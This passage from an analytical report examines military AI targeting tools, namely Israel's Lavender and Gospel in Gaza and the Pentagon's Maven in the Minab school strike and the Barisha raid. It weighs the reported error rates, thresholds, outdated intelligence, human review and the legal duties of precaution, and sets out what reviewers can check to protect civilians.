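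Three investigations describe how the Israeli military used AI targeting tools. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports the results of a *New York Times* investigation that drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people. Most of the sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet.

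According to the Post, Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. An analyst vets its recommendations, and a senior officer places those that pass in a "target bank" for later strikes. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

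Lavender reportedly learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing phone number or address. Abraham reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak.

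The Israeli military rejects much of this. In April 2024 it stated that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one (text reproduced by the AI Incident Database). Its fullest account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026), describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about people, and Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for analysts to research. Under the military's rules, neither may be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander decides whether to strike. The military says the tools make errors less likely because analysts see more of the relevant intelligence.

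Schmitt considers neither tool inherently unlawful, and thinks that failing to use them could in some circumstances breach the duty to take precautions. Schmitt acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge of how the military uses them. By contrast, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak in the German outlet netzpolitik.org, reports an analysis that finds Lavender violates humanitarian law.

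The two descriptions of Lavender may be closer than they sound. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that people define the attributes of a Hamas member, software finds everyone who fits, and analysts can view the resulting profiles as a layer of data. That could be called either a database or a list of suspects. The claim that the military has no system for predicting who is a militant is harder to accept. Three people described Lavender's scores to the Post. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. The officer may have meant a different tool, but it worked the way Lavender reportedly does.

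### What the settings reportedly were

The table compares what the three investigations report about the first weeks of the war with the military's own account.

| Setting | Reported practice | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a target | Every member of the armed wings, whatever their rank, as well as lookouts and suspected money changers | Members of organised armed groups and people taking a direct part in hostilities |
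| Threshold | Officers lowered it on days with too few targets | Lavender is not a list of operatives whom the military may attack |
| Certainty required | One human-derived source instead of two, and sometimes only a check that the target was male, or nothing | An independent examination by an analyst and approval by an intelligence officer |
| Incidental harm allowed | Up to 15 or 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant, and occasionally more than 100 for a senior commander | A separate assessment for each strike, never for a whole category |
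| Who may approve | Mid-ranking officers, for most strikes | An operational commander, with advice from other professionals |

The evidence is strongest for the limits on incidental harm. Kingsley describes an order that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, letting mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and only rarely ten or more. The *Times* verified the orders with officers who knew their content. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintains that they remained lawful, and points to the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels, and militants' efforts to hide among civilians.

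According to a defence of Israeli targeting published in The Cipher Brief, Israel's earlier precautions, such as telephone warnings to neighbours, went beyond what most law-abiding states do. Dropping them would not by itself show that Israel had broken the law. But it could still have made strikes deadlier, so anyone assessing civilian harm needs to compare the rules before and after the change, whether or not both were legal.

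Abraham's sources and the military also disagree about whether the limits replaced judgement about individual strikes. The sources say the military applied the same fixed limit to every suspected junior militant without weighing each case, while the military says its procedures forbid this. Sylvia, reasoning from the volume of strikes in the early weeks, doubts that lawyers could have examined each one rigorously and suspects that legal advice may sometimes have amounted to checking the predicted deaths against the limit. An inspector could test this by asking how often officers refused strikes that fell within the limit.

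A limit also applies only to the deaths that officers predict, so even a strict one offers little protection when the estimate is far too low. One soldier told the Post about a plan to bomb roughly 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated from mobile phone signals how many residents remained in the district, and the software showed a green light for a building if the estimate was 25 per cent or less. A commander then decided whether to bomb it. Somebody chose that threshold too, and because it is a proportion, a large block with a green light could still contain dozens of people. Kingsley reports on a strike in November 2023 on a house on the edge of Gaza City. Two survivors said 52 people were inside, and at least 42 of them died. The military's usual formula would have suggested that only a handful of people were there.

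### The reported error rate

The most widely quoted figure about Lavender is an error rate of 10 per cent. Abraham reports that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The military then let officers adopt its lists automatically. The 10 per cent is the share of flags that were wrong, which is the figure a reviewer should want, but it describes only one sample at whatever threshold the military was using at the time.

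A later Lieber Institute article applies the rate to all 37,000 people and concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The calculation gives 3,700, but the true number could well be higher. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the total varied with "where you set the bar", and that at times Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence staff. As in the invented town, the flags added by lowering a threshold are usually less accurate than the earlier ones.

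The small share of fighters in the population is another reason for doubt. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and Schmitt puts the strength of Hamas's armed wing at 30,000 to 40,000, with a few thousand more in Islamic Jihad. For only 3,700 of 37,000 flags to be wrong, the system would have to flag fewer than two in every thousand civilians while finding most of the fighters. In the invented town, the strict threshold wrongly flags two in every thousand civilians but finds only half the combatants. A sample of a few hundred from an earlier list can't establish whether Lavender did better than that model.

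The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition of a link to Hamas, they may have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

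None of this shows how many people died because they were misidentified. The military did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender flagged, and it denies that a kill list existed. Even a fully accurate list would have left the families of the people on it at risk. According to Abraham's sources, the military routinely attacked suspected militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there.

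### The dispute over review time

B. told Abraham that checking a person whom Lavender had flagged took about 20 seconds, just long enough to confirm from the voice that the target was a man. B. said a human contributed nothing at this stage except "a stamp of approval". Lavender was meant to find members of armed wings that have no women, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. The check could not identify a civilian man who had been flagged by mistake, for example because a militant had given him an old phone.

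Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) study how West Point cadets respond to advice from algorithms in *What is Human in Judgment?* In a footnote, they call the early reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". They suggest that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted, that is, Israel's rules of engagement. They do not examine the question further and treat the controversies over Gaza as beyond the study's scope.

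The footnote's only source, the *Washington Post* investigation, only partly supports the correction. The Post reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, which contradicts the idea that everyone decided in seconds. But it also reports that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's output, and that at certain times the only check required was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account.

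At least eight officers told Kingsley and colleagues at the *Times* that the amount of verification similarly varied between units. Some officers confirmed that someone was a militant only after hearing them talk about belonging to Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy, and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

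Schmitt objects that the 20-second check was one step in a longer process, and B.'s account partly supports this. B. made dozens of these checks a day, which together would take less than an hour, and each target still went through an examination of collateral damage. But finding out when someone is at home and how many relatives are there does not test whether that person is a fighter. If the 20-second check does not establish that, the later steps are unlikely to catch a mistake.

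Some units probably did check targets for only seconds, mainly junior targets early in the war, but this was probably not how the whole military worked. The published evidence doesn't show how common these checks were. The military's account of its rules can't settle this either, because the officers were describing what they did, not what the rules required of analysts. The military last updated that account in 2026, so an inspector would also need the version in force in October 2023.

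Kahn and colleagues' argument about the commanders' role is stronger, but short reviews and accepted confidence levels are compatible explanations. According to B., the short check became the protocol because the system was "getting it right" most of the time. Commanders accepted a 10 per cent error rate, which made a longer check seem unnecessary. Reviewers can also accept wrong advice without being told to, but the officers in Abraham's account say the military asked them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order.

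### Whether the settings explain the harm

On one view, the software hardly matters compared with how people set it. Sylvia concludes that any failures of accuracy or discrimination in targeting "must be blamed solely on human choices".

The timing in Gaza supports this. Within hours of the Hamas attack, the military raised its limit to 20 civilians and added the lowest-ranking fighters to its target list, about two weeks before it reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically. A senior officer told the *Times*, without mentioning new software, that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

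The limits also changed while the tools remained available. B. told Abraham that after the first week the number of civilians officers could endanger fell from 15 to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because they couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home. Then the number rose again. Kingsley reports that from 5 November 2023 officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. Tighter rules can't account for the whole drop, since Israel was also conserving ammunition. But B.'s account suggests that a lower limit could stop strikes that the tools had made possible.

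New testimony also emphasizes human decisions. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel. In *‘NAZA’*, the directors Abraham and Szor (2026) describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. Abraham also wrote the original Lavender investigation, so the film adds witnesses but does not independently check that investigation.

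The opposing view is that forces loosen their settings because a tool has made doing so worthwhile. Permission to strike every junior fighter has little effect if nobody can find them. Before the war, an officer had to establish that a person was a senior member of Hamas, where they lived and when they were at home. Officers could do this for a few dozen commanders but not for tens of thousands of low-ranking members. The military also used up much of its prewar target bank within days. Some people familiar with its practices told the Post that automation had made the higher limits on civilian deaths possible.

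In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues most forcefully that better precision encourages more force, and that AI removed the shortage of targets that had held the army back. The essay retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had hit 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

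The same anecdote also counts against the essay's conclusion that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets," and told the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed just as heavily without the software. But the software clearly could provide a named person or a specific object to justify each strike, which matters in an army whose procedures require one.

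Others expect that making targets easier to generate will save lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. But in Gaza the list of targets kept growing, and the war had already lasted 14 months when the Post published his remark.

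The best evidence that the tools affected the settings comes from officers who describe changing them to keep up the pace of attacks. B. said superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen, though no senior commander had asked for this. These are two people's recollections, but any force that measures success by targets struck would face the same pressure. People first loosened the limits for reasons that had little to do with Lavender. Later changes appear to have been easier because lowering the threshold immediately produced more names.

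This makes it risky to rely on limits that apply to one strike at a time. A limit of 20 deaths per strike does not limit total deaths if the supply of targets is almost endless. On 8 October 2023, an Israeli order set a daily cap of 500 on the number of civilians whom all strikes in Gaza could endanger, which would allow 25 strikes at the maximum of 20. The leadership removed the cap two days later. Kingsley quotes Schmitt's warning that officers might have read the 500 as a quota to fill, so a cap on the total needs to state clearly that it is not a goal.

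A force can also prevent people who are under pressure to produce targets from changing the threshold, and require someone more senior to give a written reason for every change. An inspector can then compare the dates of the changes with the daily number of strikes. If the threshold drops whenever targets run low, the force is choosing its standard of evidence to suit the number of strikes it wants.

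## Checking the intelligence behind a recommendation

Even a strict threshold does not protect civilians when the record behind a recommendation is wrong. Suppose soldiers left a barracks in 2014 and a clinic moved in, but nobody updated the military's database. A tool that relies on the database may recommend the building with a very high score, because the location, the outline and the label all match. The software can repeat this kind of mistake across thousands of records in the time an analyst would need to read one file.

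### How one old record can look like several

An operator who opens the file on this building might find the following items. The example is invented.

| Item in the file | Date on the item | Basis for calling the building a barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | 2012 | One analyst's report from 2012 |
| Label on the digital map | 2026 | The database entry |
| Satellite image with a caption | 2025 | The caption repeats the database entry |
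| Target summary | 2026 | The map and the captioned image |

A target file can appear to contain four sources, three of them recent, even though only one person ever established what the building was, and did so before a clinic moved in. An operator who sees only the summary or a coloured box on the map cannot discover this by looking more closely, because the items all agree and a clinic can look much like a barracks from above.

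Agreement between two sources is reassuring only if one did not copy the other. If two independent sources each misidentify 10 per cent of civilian buildings as military, both will be wrong about only 1 per cent of them. If the second source copies the first, both will be wrong about 10 per cent.

Records also go out of date, even if every one was correct at the start. If 2 per cent of the military buildings on a list pass into civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 buildings will contain about 20 outdated entries after one year and about 180 after ten.

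Testing may not reveal the problem if engineers check the tool's answers against the same database, because they will count the clinic as a correct identification. A high score would then show only that the tool reproduces the database.

The wrong label can also distort the collateral damage estimate. Planners who believe the building is a barracks will assume that the people inside are soldiers, so they won't count the patients as civilians at risk. One outdated entry can therefore cause both the check on the target and the check on incidental harm to fail.

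### The strike on the school in Minab

An outdated record appears to have contributed to the deadliest known mistake of the US campaign against Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, found that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, so the site had been divided for about ten years or more.

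US military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg (investigation summarised in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The records may have been neglected because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China (The New York Times, 2026).

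The Pentagon has not said how old the images in the target file were. An image from after 2016 should have shown the wall dividing the site, but the wall alone would not have shown who used each part. Public sources could have provided that information. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes what anyone searching for the school could have found.

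It is also unclear when the school became a possible target. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that some of the intelligence on Iranian targets was several years old and that officials added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the war. The school may have been among the new locations, or planners may have listed it years earlier as part of the base.

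Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, and some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted the recommendations too much.

At least three checks reportedly failed or never took place:

- **Re-verification of old intelligence.** Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to verify outdated intelligence again, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the sources blamed this decision directly for the strike.
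- **Assessment by civilian-harm specialists.** They did not examine the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.
- **Confirmation of a report about a commander.** A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report.

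CNN's account suggests that someone saw a warning about the age of the intelligence and carried on. An operator looking at the finished recommendation later in the process may have had no reason to doubt it.

The missiles struck during the school day, between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. The provincial governor put the time at about 10.45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an activist outlet's account of the UN report, says two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, killing many of the children who had moved there. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound.

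Counts of the dead differ. Michigan Public (2026) and UN News (2026) published early figures in March. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count, and *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press) gives the figure from Iranian state media.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 civilians |
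| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 |
| Chair of the UN mission, March, in UN News | More than 168 |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168, most of them children |
| Amnesty International | 156, including more than 120 children |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers |
| UN mission, September, in EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |

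There is still no final count, but the figures of 156 and 157 are probably the most reliable, because the numbers of children reported with them are fairly consistent and the UN mission settled on a lower total than its chair had given in March. Some of the higher figures may come from confused reporting. For example, The New Arab attributes to Iranian state media a count of 168 children plus 14 teachers, whereas Associated Press gives 168 as the total.

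### What the evidence establishes

The evidence that US missiles hit the school is strong. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and Shalev notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, but an official told Michigan Public that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American attack. The administration has not formally accepted responsibility. In July the Associated Press (2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

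The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or from the attack on the base next door. It found no evidence of military use of the school. These findings are consistent with an outdated record, since planners could have targeted the building while believing that it was still military.

The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It judged that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

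That conclusion about awareness is less secure than the one about the point of impact, because two direct hits on the centre of a building are good evidence of where someone aimed but cannot show what the planners knew. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and that their findings captured only part of what happened, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Their 73 interviews covered Iran's repression of protesters as well as the US strikes. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. If CNN's sources are right, the ignored warnings would support the finding of recklessness, because people who dismiss a warning at least know of the risk. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, mainly by attacking the Human Rights Council, and their published statements did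 not address the evidence about the school.

Most of what the public knows about the database and Maven comes from unnamed officials. The accounts from Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are consistent, but they may partly describe the same internal discussions. The UN report does not independently settle the point either. The passage Anzalone quotes cites civil society organisations for the view that failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, were the most likely explanation, and some of those organisations may have relied on the same press reports. Outdated intelligence is still the best-supported explanation, given that the school was once part of the base, but the claim that Maven recommended the site rests mainly on Bloomberg's sources.

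Because a commander was supposedly in the building, it is unclear how much the old database label contributed to the strike. A new report about the commander may have seemed credible because the database already listed the building as an IRGC facility. Or the report may have led planners to choose the building, with the old label making little difference. Updating the database would have been enough to prevent the strike only if planners would then have recognised the school and weighed the children's lives against the value of killing the commander.

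Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. David Petraeus, a retired US general assessing the case from outside, believes that a person made the final decision. These statements are compatible with Bloomberg's account that Maven recommended the site and people decided to attack it. If Maven accurately reproduced a false label, Palantir can reasonably say that the program did not malfunction, but that would not show that the recommendation was safe to rely on.

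The Pentagon's inquiry could resolve much of this. Its findings could show who last checked the database entry, how old the images were, whether the school was on a no-strike list, whether the site was a planned target before Maven recommended it, who saw the warnings, and who had the authority to dismiss them. According to The New York Times, investigators examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the defense secretary for a release date. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, and Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

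### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence to show what civilians are doing around possible targets. It has also tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

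These changes address the reported causes quite directly. Comparing the label "IRGC facility" with the school's website would probably have produced a flag. But a flag for inconsistency requires at least two sources that disagree, and a village school without a website, in an area that satellites rarely photograph, might not produce one. The absence of a flag therefore does not prove that the target is military. Open sources can also be false, and an enemy has reason to make a military building look civilian online.

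More importantly, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, the official records that other systems and planners rely on. If Maven flags an entry and an analyst removes the building from one day's list, the old label stays in the database until someone with the authority to change it does. Another program could use that label the next day, or planners could use it in a later campaign.

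There is good reason not to let the software rewrite these records. If it wrongly changed a clinic to a barracks, every system that used the database would receive the wrong entry. But a person then has to receive each flag, investigate it and correct the entry. An inspector can ask how many flags are unresolved, how long the oldest has waited, and whether a commander may approve a strike while a flag on the target remains open.

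More warnings may achieve little if people can still dismiss them to save time. CNN's sources described a platform that already warned about old intelligence before the strike. A stronger safeguard would block a target until someone added a recent source or a senior officer explained in writing why the strike should proceed without one. This would delay some attacks on real military targets, and the delays would be especially damaging on the first day of a war, when commanders want to hit many sites before the enemy can react. For a fixed building, though, planners can often check the intelligence well before the war begins.

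### Why the legal duty begins before the final check

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that attackers have a duty to verify a target at every stage where a feasible precaution could reduce the chance of attacking a civilian or civilian object by mistake. Debate about the legality of AI targeting tends to focus on how much time the person approving the recommendation had, or how far they trusted the machine, which Wolf considers too narrow.

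The table lists those stages, and the examples on the right apply them to a site like the one in Minab. Wolf wrote before the strike and mainly discusses Lavender, without assuming the reports about it are accurate.

| Stage | What people decide | How a mistake could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which objects, or classes of object, are lawful targets | They treat everything the IRGC has ever owned as military |
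| Choice of method | How to sort objects into targets and non-targets | They rely on a database without current observation |
| Choice of features | Which signs identify a target | They accept a ten-year-old label as a sign of present use |
| Classification | Whether this object belongs to the class | The tool proposes the school and an operator confirms it |
| Identification and location | Whether this is the particular object they meant to attack | They confuse the school with a building inside the base |

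Wolf reasons from the purpose of the rule, which is to protect civilians from mistaken attacks. If the duty covered only some stages, carelessness at another could undo all the protection. For example, lawyers might study a factory thoroughly and correctly conclude that it is military, but commanders might then order an attack from so high that the pilots cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. The lawyers' careful work would not protect the people in those other factories.

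Wolf also quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee's summary of the duty supports this view, though it is not a court ruling. It wrote in 2000 that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system to collect and evaluate information" about potential targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. On this reading, a state cannot defend a strike based on outdated records merely by showing that a human approved the recommendation.

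A possible objection is that Additional Protocol I places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An analyst who labelled a building correctly in 2012 was not planning an attack in 2026, and neither was the engineer who connected the database to the software. The committee's wording partly answers this by making commanders responsible for the system that supplies their information. They need a working way to find and replace old entries, but do not have to guarantee that every entry is correct.

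The duty also covers only what is "feasible", which Wolf explains means practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. More checking can slow operations, tie up staff and let some real targets escape, and a force may weigh these drawbacks against the number of civilians that checking would save. If a rocket launcher is about to fire, even a short delay could get people killed. It is much harder to argue that checking a fixed building was not feasible when officials had spent years preparing the target list and the school had a website. Amnesty International concluded that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known that the school was there and would be full before midday.

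### What a reviewer can ask for

A reviewer can examine a target file before a strike, or a random sample of files after a campaign. The most useful date in a file is when someone last established how people were using the building, which may be much earlier than the date on the summary, the map or the latest database update. For each source, the reviewer should ask who or what first supplied the information, when, and what they observed. A label that nobody can trace to its origin should not count as verification. The reviewer should also see any warnings about old intelligence, along with who dismissed each one and why. If staff dismissed almost every warning, the warnings were not working as a check.

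The reviewer can test whether the sources are independent by tracing them back and counting the separate origins. The invented file on the clinic has four items but only one origin for its claim that the building is a barracks. The reviewer can also ask what each source is evidence of. For example, an intercepted call may show that a commander plans to visit a building, but it does not show that the building is military or that the other people inside are soldiers.

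The file should record a check of the proposed point of impact and the surrounding area against the current no-strike list. A reviewer needs to know when schools and clinics were last added to the list, and who supplied those entries. If the list and the recommendation rely on the same outdated database, a building's absence from the list is not independent evidence that it is unprotected. Local maps, schools' websites and aid agencies' records may show sites that the list omits. If a building appears on both the target list and the no-strike list, it should go back to an analyst to investigate, even if the target entry is more recent.

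Finally, an analyst should check the target again shortly before the strike, using new images or other current information. The time of day matters because a schoolyard that is empty in a picture taken at night may be full the next morning. The analyst should describe what the building appears to be before seeing its label, because someone who already expects a naval facility may see one in an ambiguous image. If the new information is inconclusive, the analyst should note that in the file, and the commander should not treat the old label as confirmed.

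## Reviewing a recommendation before a strike

A reviewer can have current, well-sourced intelligence and still misunderstand what the tool has found. When software draws a box labelled "vehicle" on a drone video, it has found that part of the image resembles the vehicles in its training data. The label doesn't show whether the vehicle is military or whether the people in it intend to attack anyone. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that such software identifies what is in front of the camera. Anything else needed to justify a strike has to come from other evidence and the people who weigh it.

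### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strikes killed two men in a van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who lost his right hand. Barakat says the three had finished work at an olive press and his friends were driving him home. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

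The US military rejects the claim that it harmed civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had shown hostile intent and come towards US forces. A confidential Pentagon report from 2020 concluded that the men posed a threat because they had not heeded warning fire. Central Command said it had ordered no formal investigation because it considered the allegations "not credible".

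NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the timing from that report, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. At 11.26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had fought other people moments before. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres down the road. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At that speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres, so the people watching would have had roughly ten times as long to think about the van as the driver had to understand the warning.

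After the first hit, a pilot took secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, and US forces fired again at the men as they fled. The military later could not establish what had exploded. A defence official initially said the van had fired on US helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that no one had fired from it. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record of one. NPR found no sign that investigators had contacted Barakat. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the Pentagon began a second review in 2024, but Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

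The published evidence points more towards farm workers than fighters, although the troops had some reason to worry about a vehicle driving towards them during a raid. Receipts show that Barakat had carried olives to a press in the days before. Larry Lewis, whose CNA research traced the causes of civilian harm, told NPR that the strike looked like a misidentification.

Maven detected a vehicle that was on the road, which an engineer testing the software would count as a success. Nothing suggests that Maven made a mistake. The error probably came later, when people drew further conclusions from the detection.

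| Claim | Evidence it needs | What happened at Barisha |
|---|---|---|
| There is a vehicle on the road | An image | Maven reportedly detected one |
| The people inside are hostile | Their behaviour over time, other intelligence, or their response to a warning they could understand | Troops inferred it from the van's approach and its failure to stop |
| An attack is lawful and necessary now | All of the above, plus the danger of waiting and the risk to civilians | People decided within about a minute, in the dark |

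A detector that is often wrong can still be useful if people treat its output only as a reason to look. When the Maven team first took its software to US special forces in Somalia, it assessed each frame of video separately, so the detections flickered on and off. It also picked up everything, Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), and the analysts soon stopped using it. Later, during a live operation, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had spotted. At that stage more than half of Maven's detections were still incorrect, according to Lawfare. That error rate is tolerable if each false detection takes an analyst a few seconds to check, but it would be disastrous if a commander treated each detection as a target.

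### When one output combines several judgements

Newer tools often recommend actions as well as label objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive outputs in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from researcher Arthur Holland Michel. A descriptive output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive one might give 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and propose striking it with long-range artillery.

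A strike recommendation combines judgements that different people used to make separately. Suppose a tool gives a 95 per cent probability that an object is a tank. If it is a tank, there is a 90 per cent chance that it belongs to the enemy, and if it is an enemy tank, there is a 90 per cent chance that it still works and has a crew. The chance that all three are true is then only 77 per cent. Each step looks fairly safe, but the conclusion would be wrong nearly one time in four. A reviewer who sees only "tank, 95%" beside a proposed strike could easily take 95 per cent as the probability that the whole conclusion is right.

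Holland Michel worries that merging the steps leaves the reviewer to decide only whether to trust the system. A reviewer who sees the steps separately can accept the first and question the third, for example by asking whether the tank has moved since yesterday.

Even a separate score may measure only how closely an object resembles examples in the training data. A score of 85 means an 85 per cent chance of being right only if people have tested the tool in similar conditions and found about 85 in every 100 such outputs correct. The ICRC believes that relying on any one output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess information from all available sources.

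### Why reviewers follow wrong advice or refuse right advice

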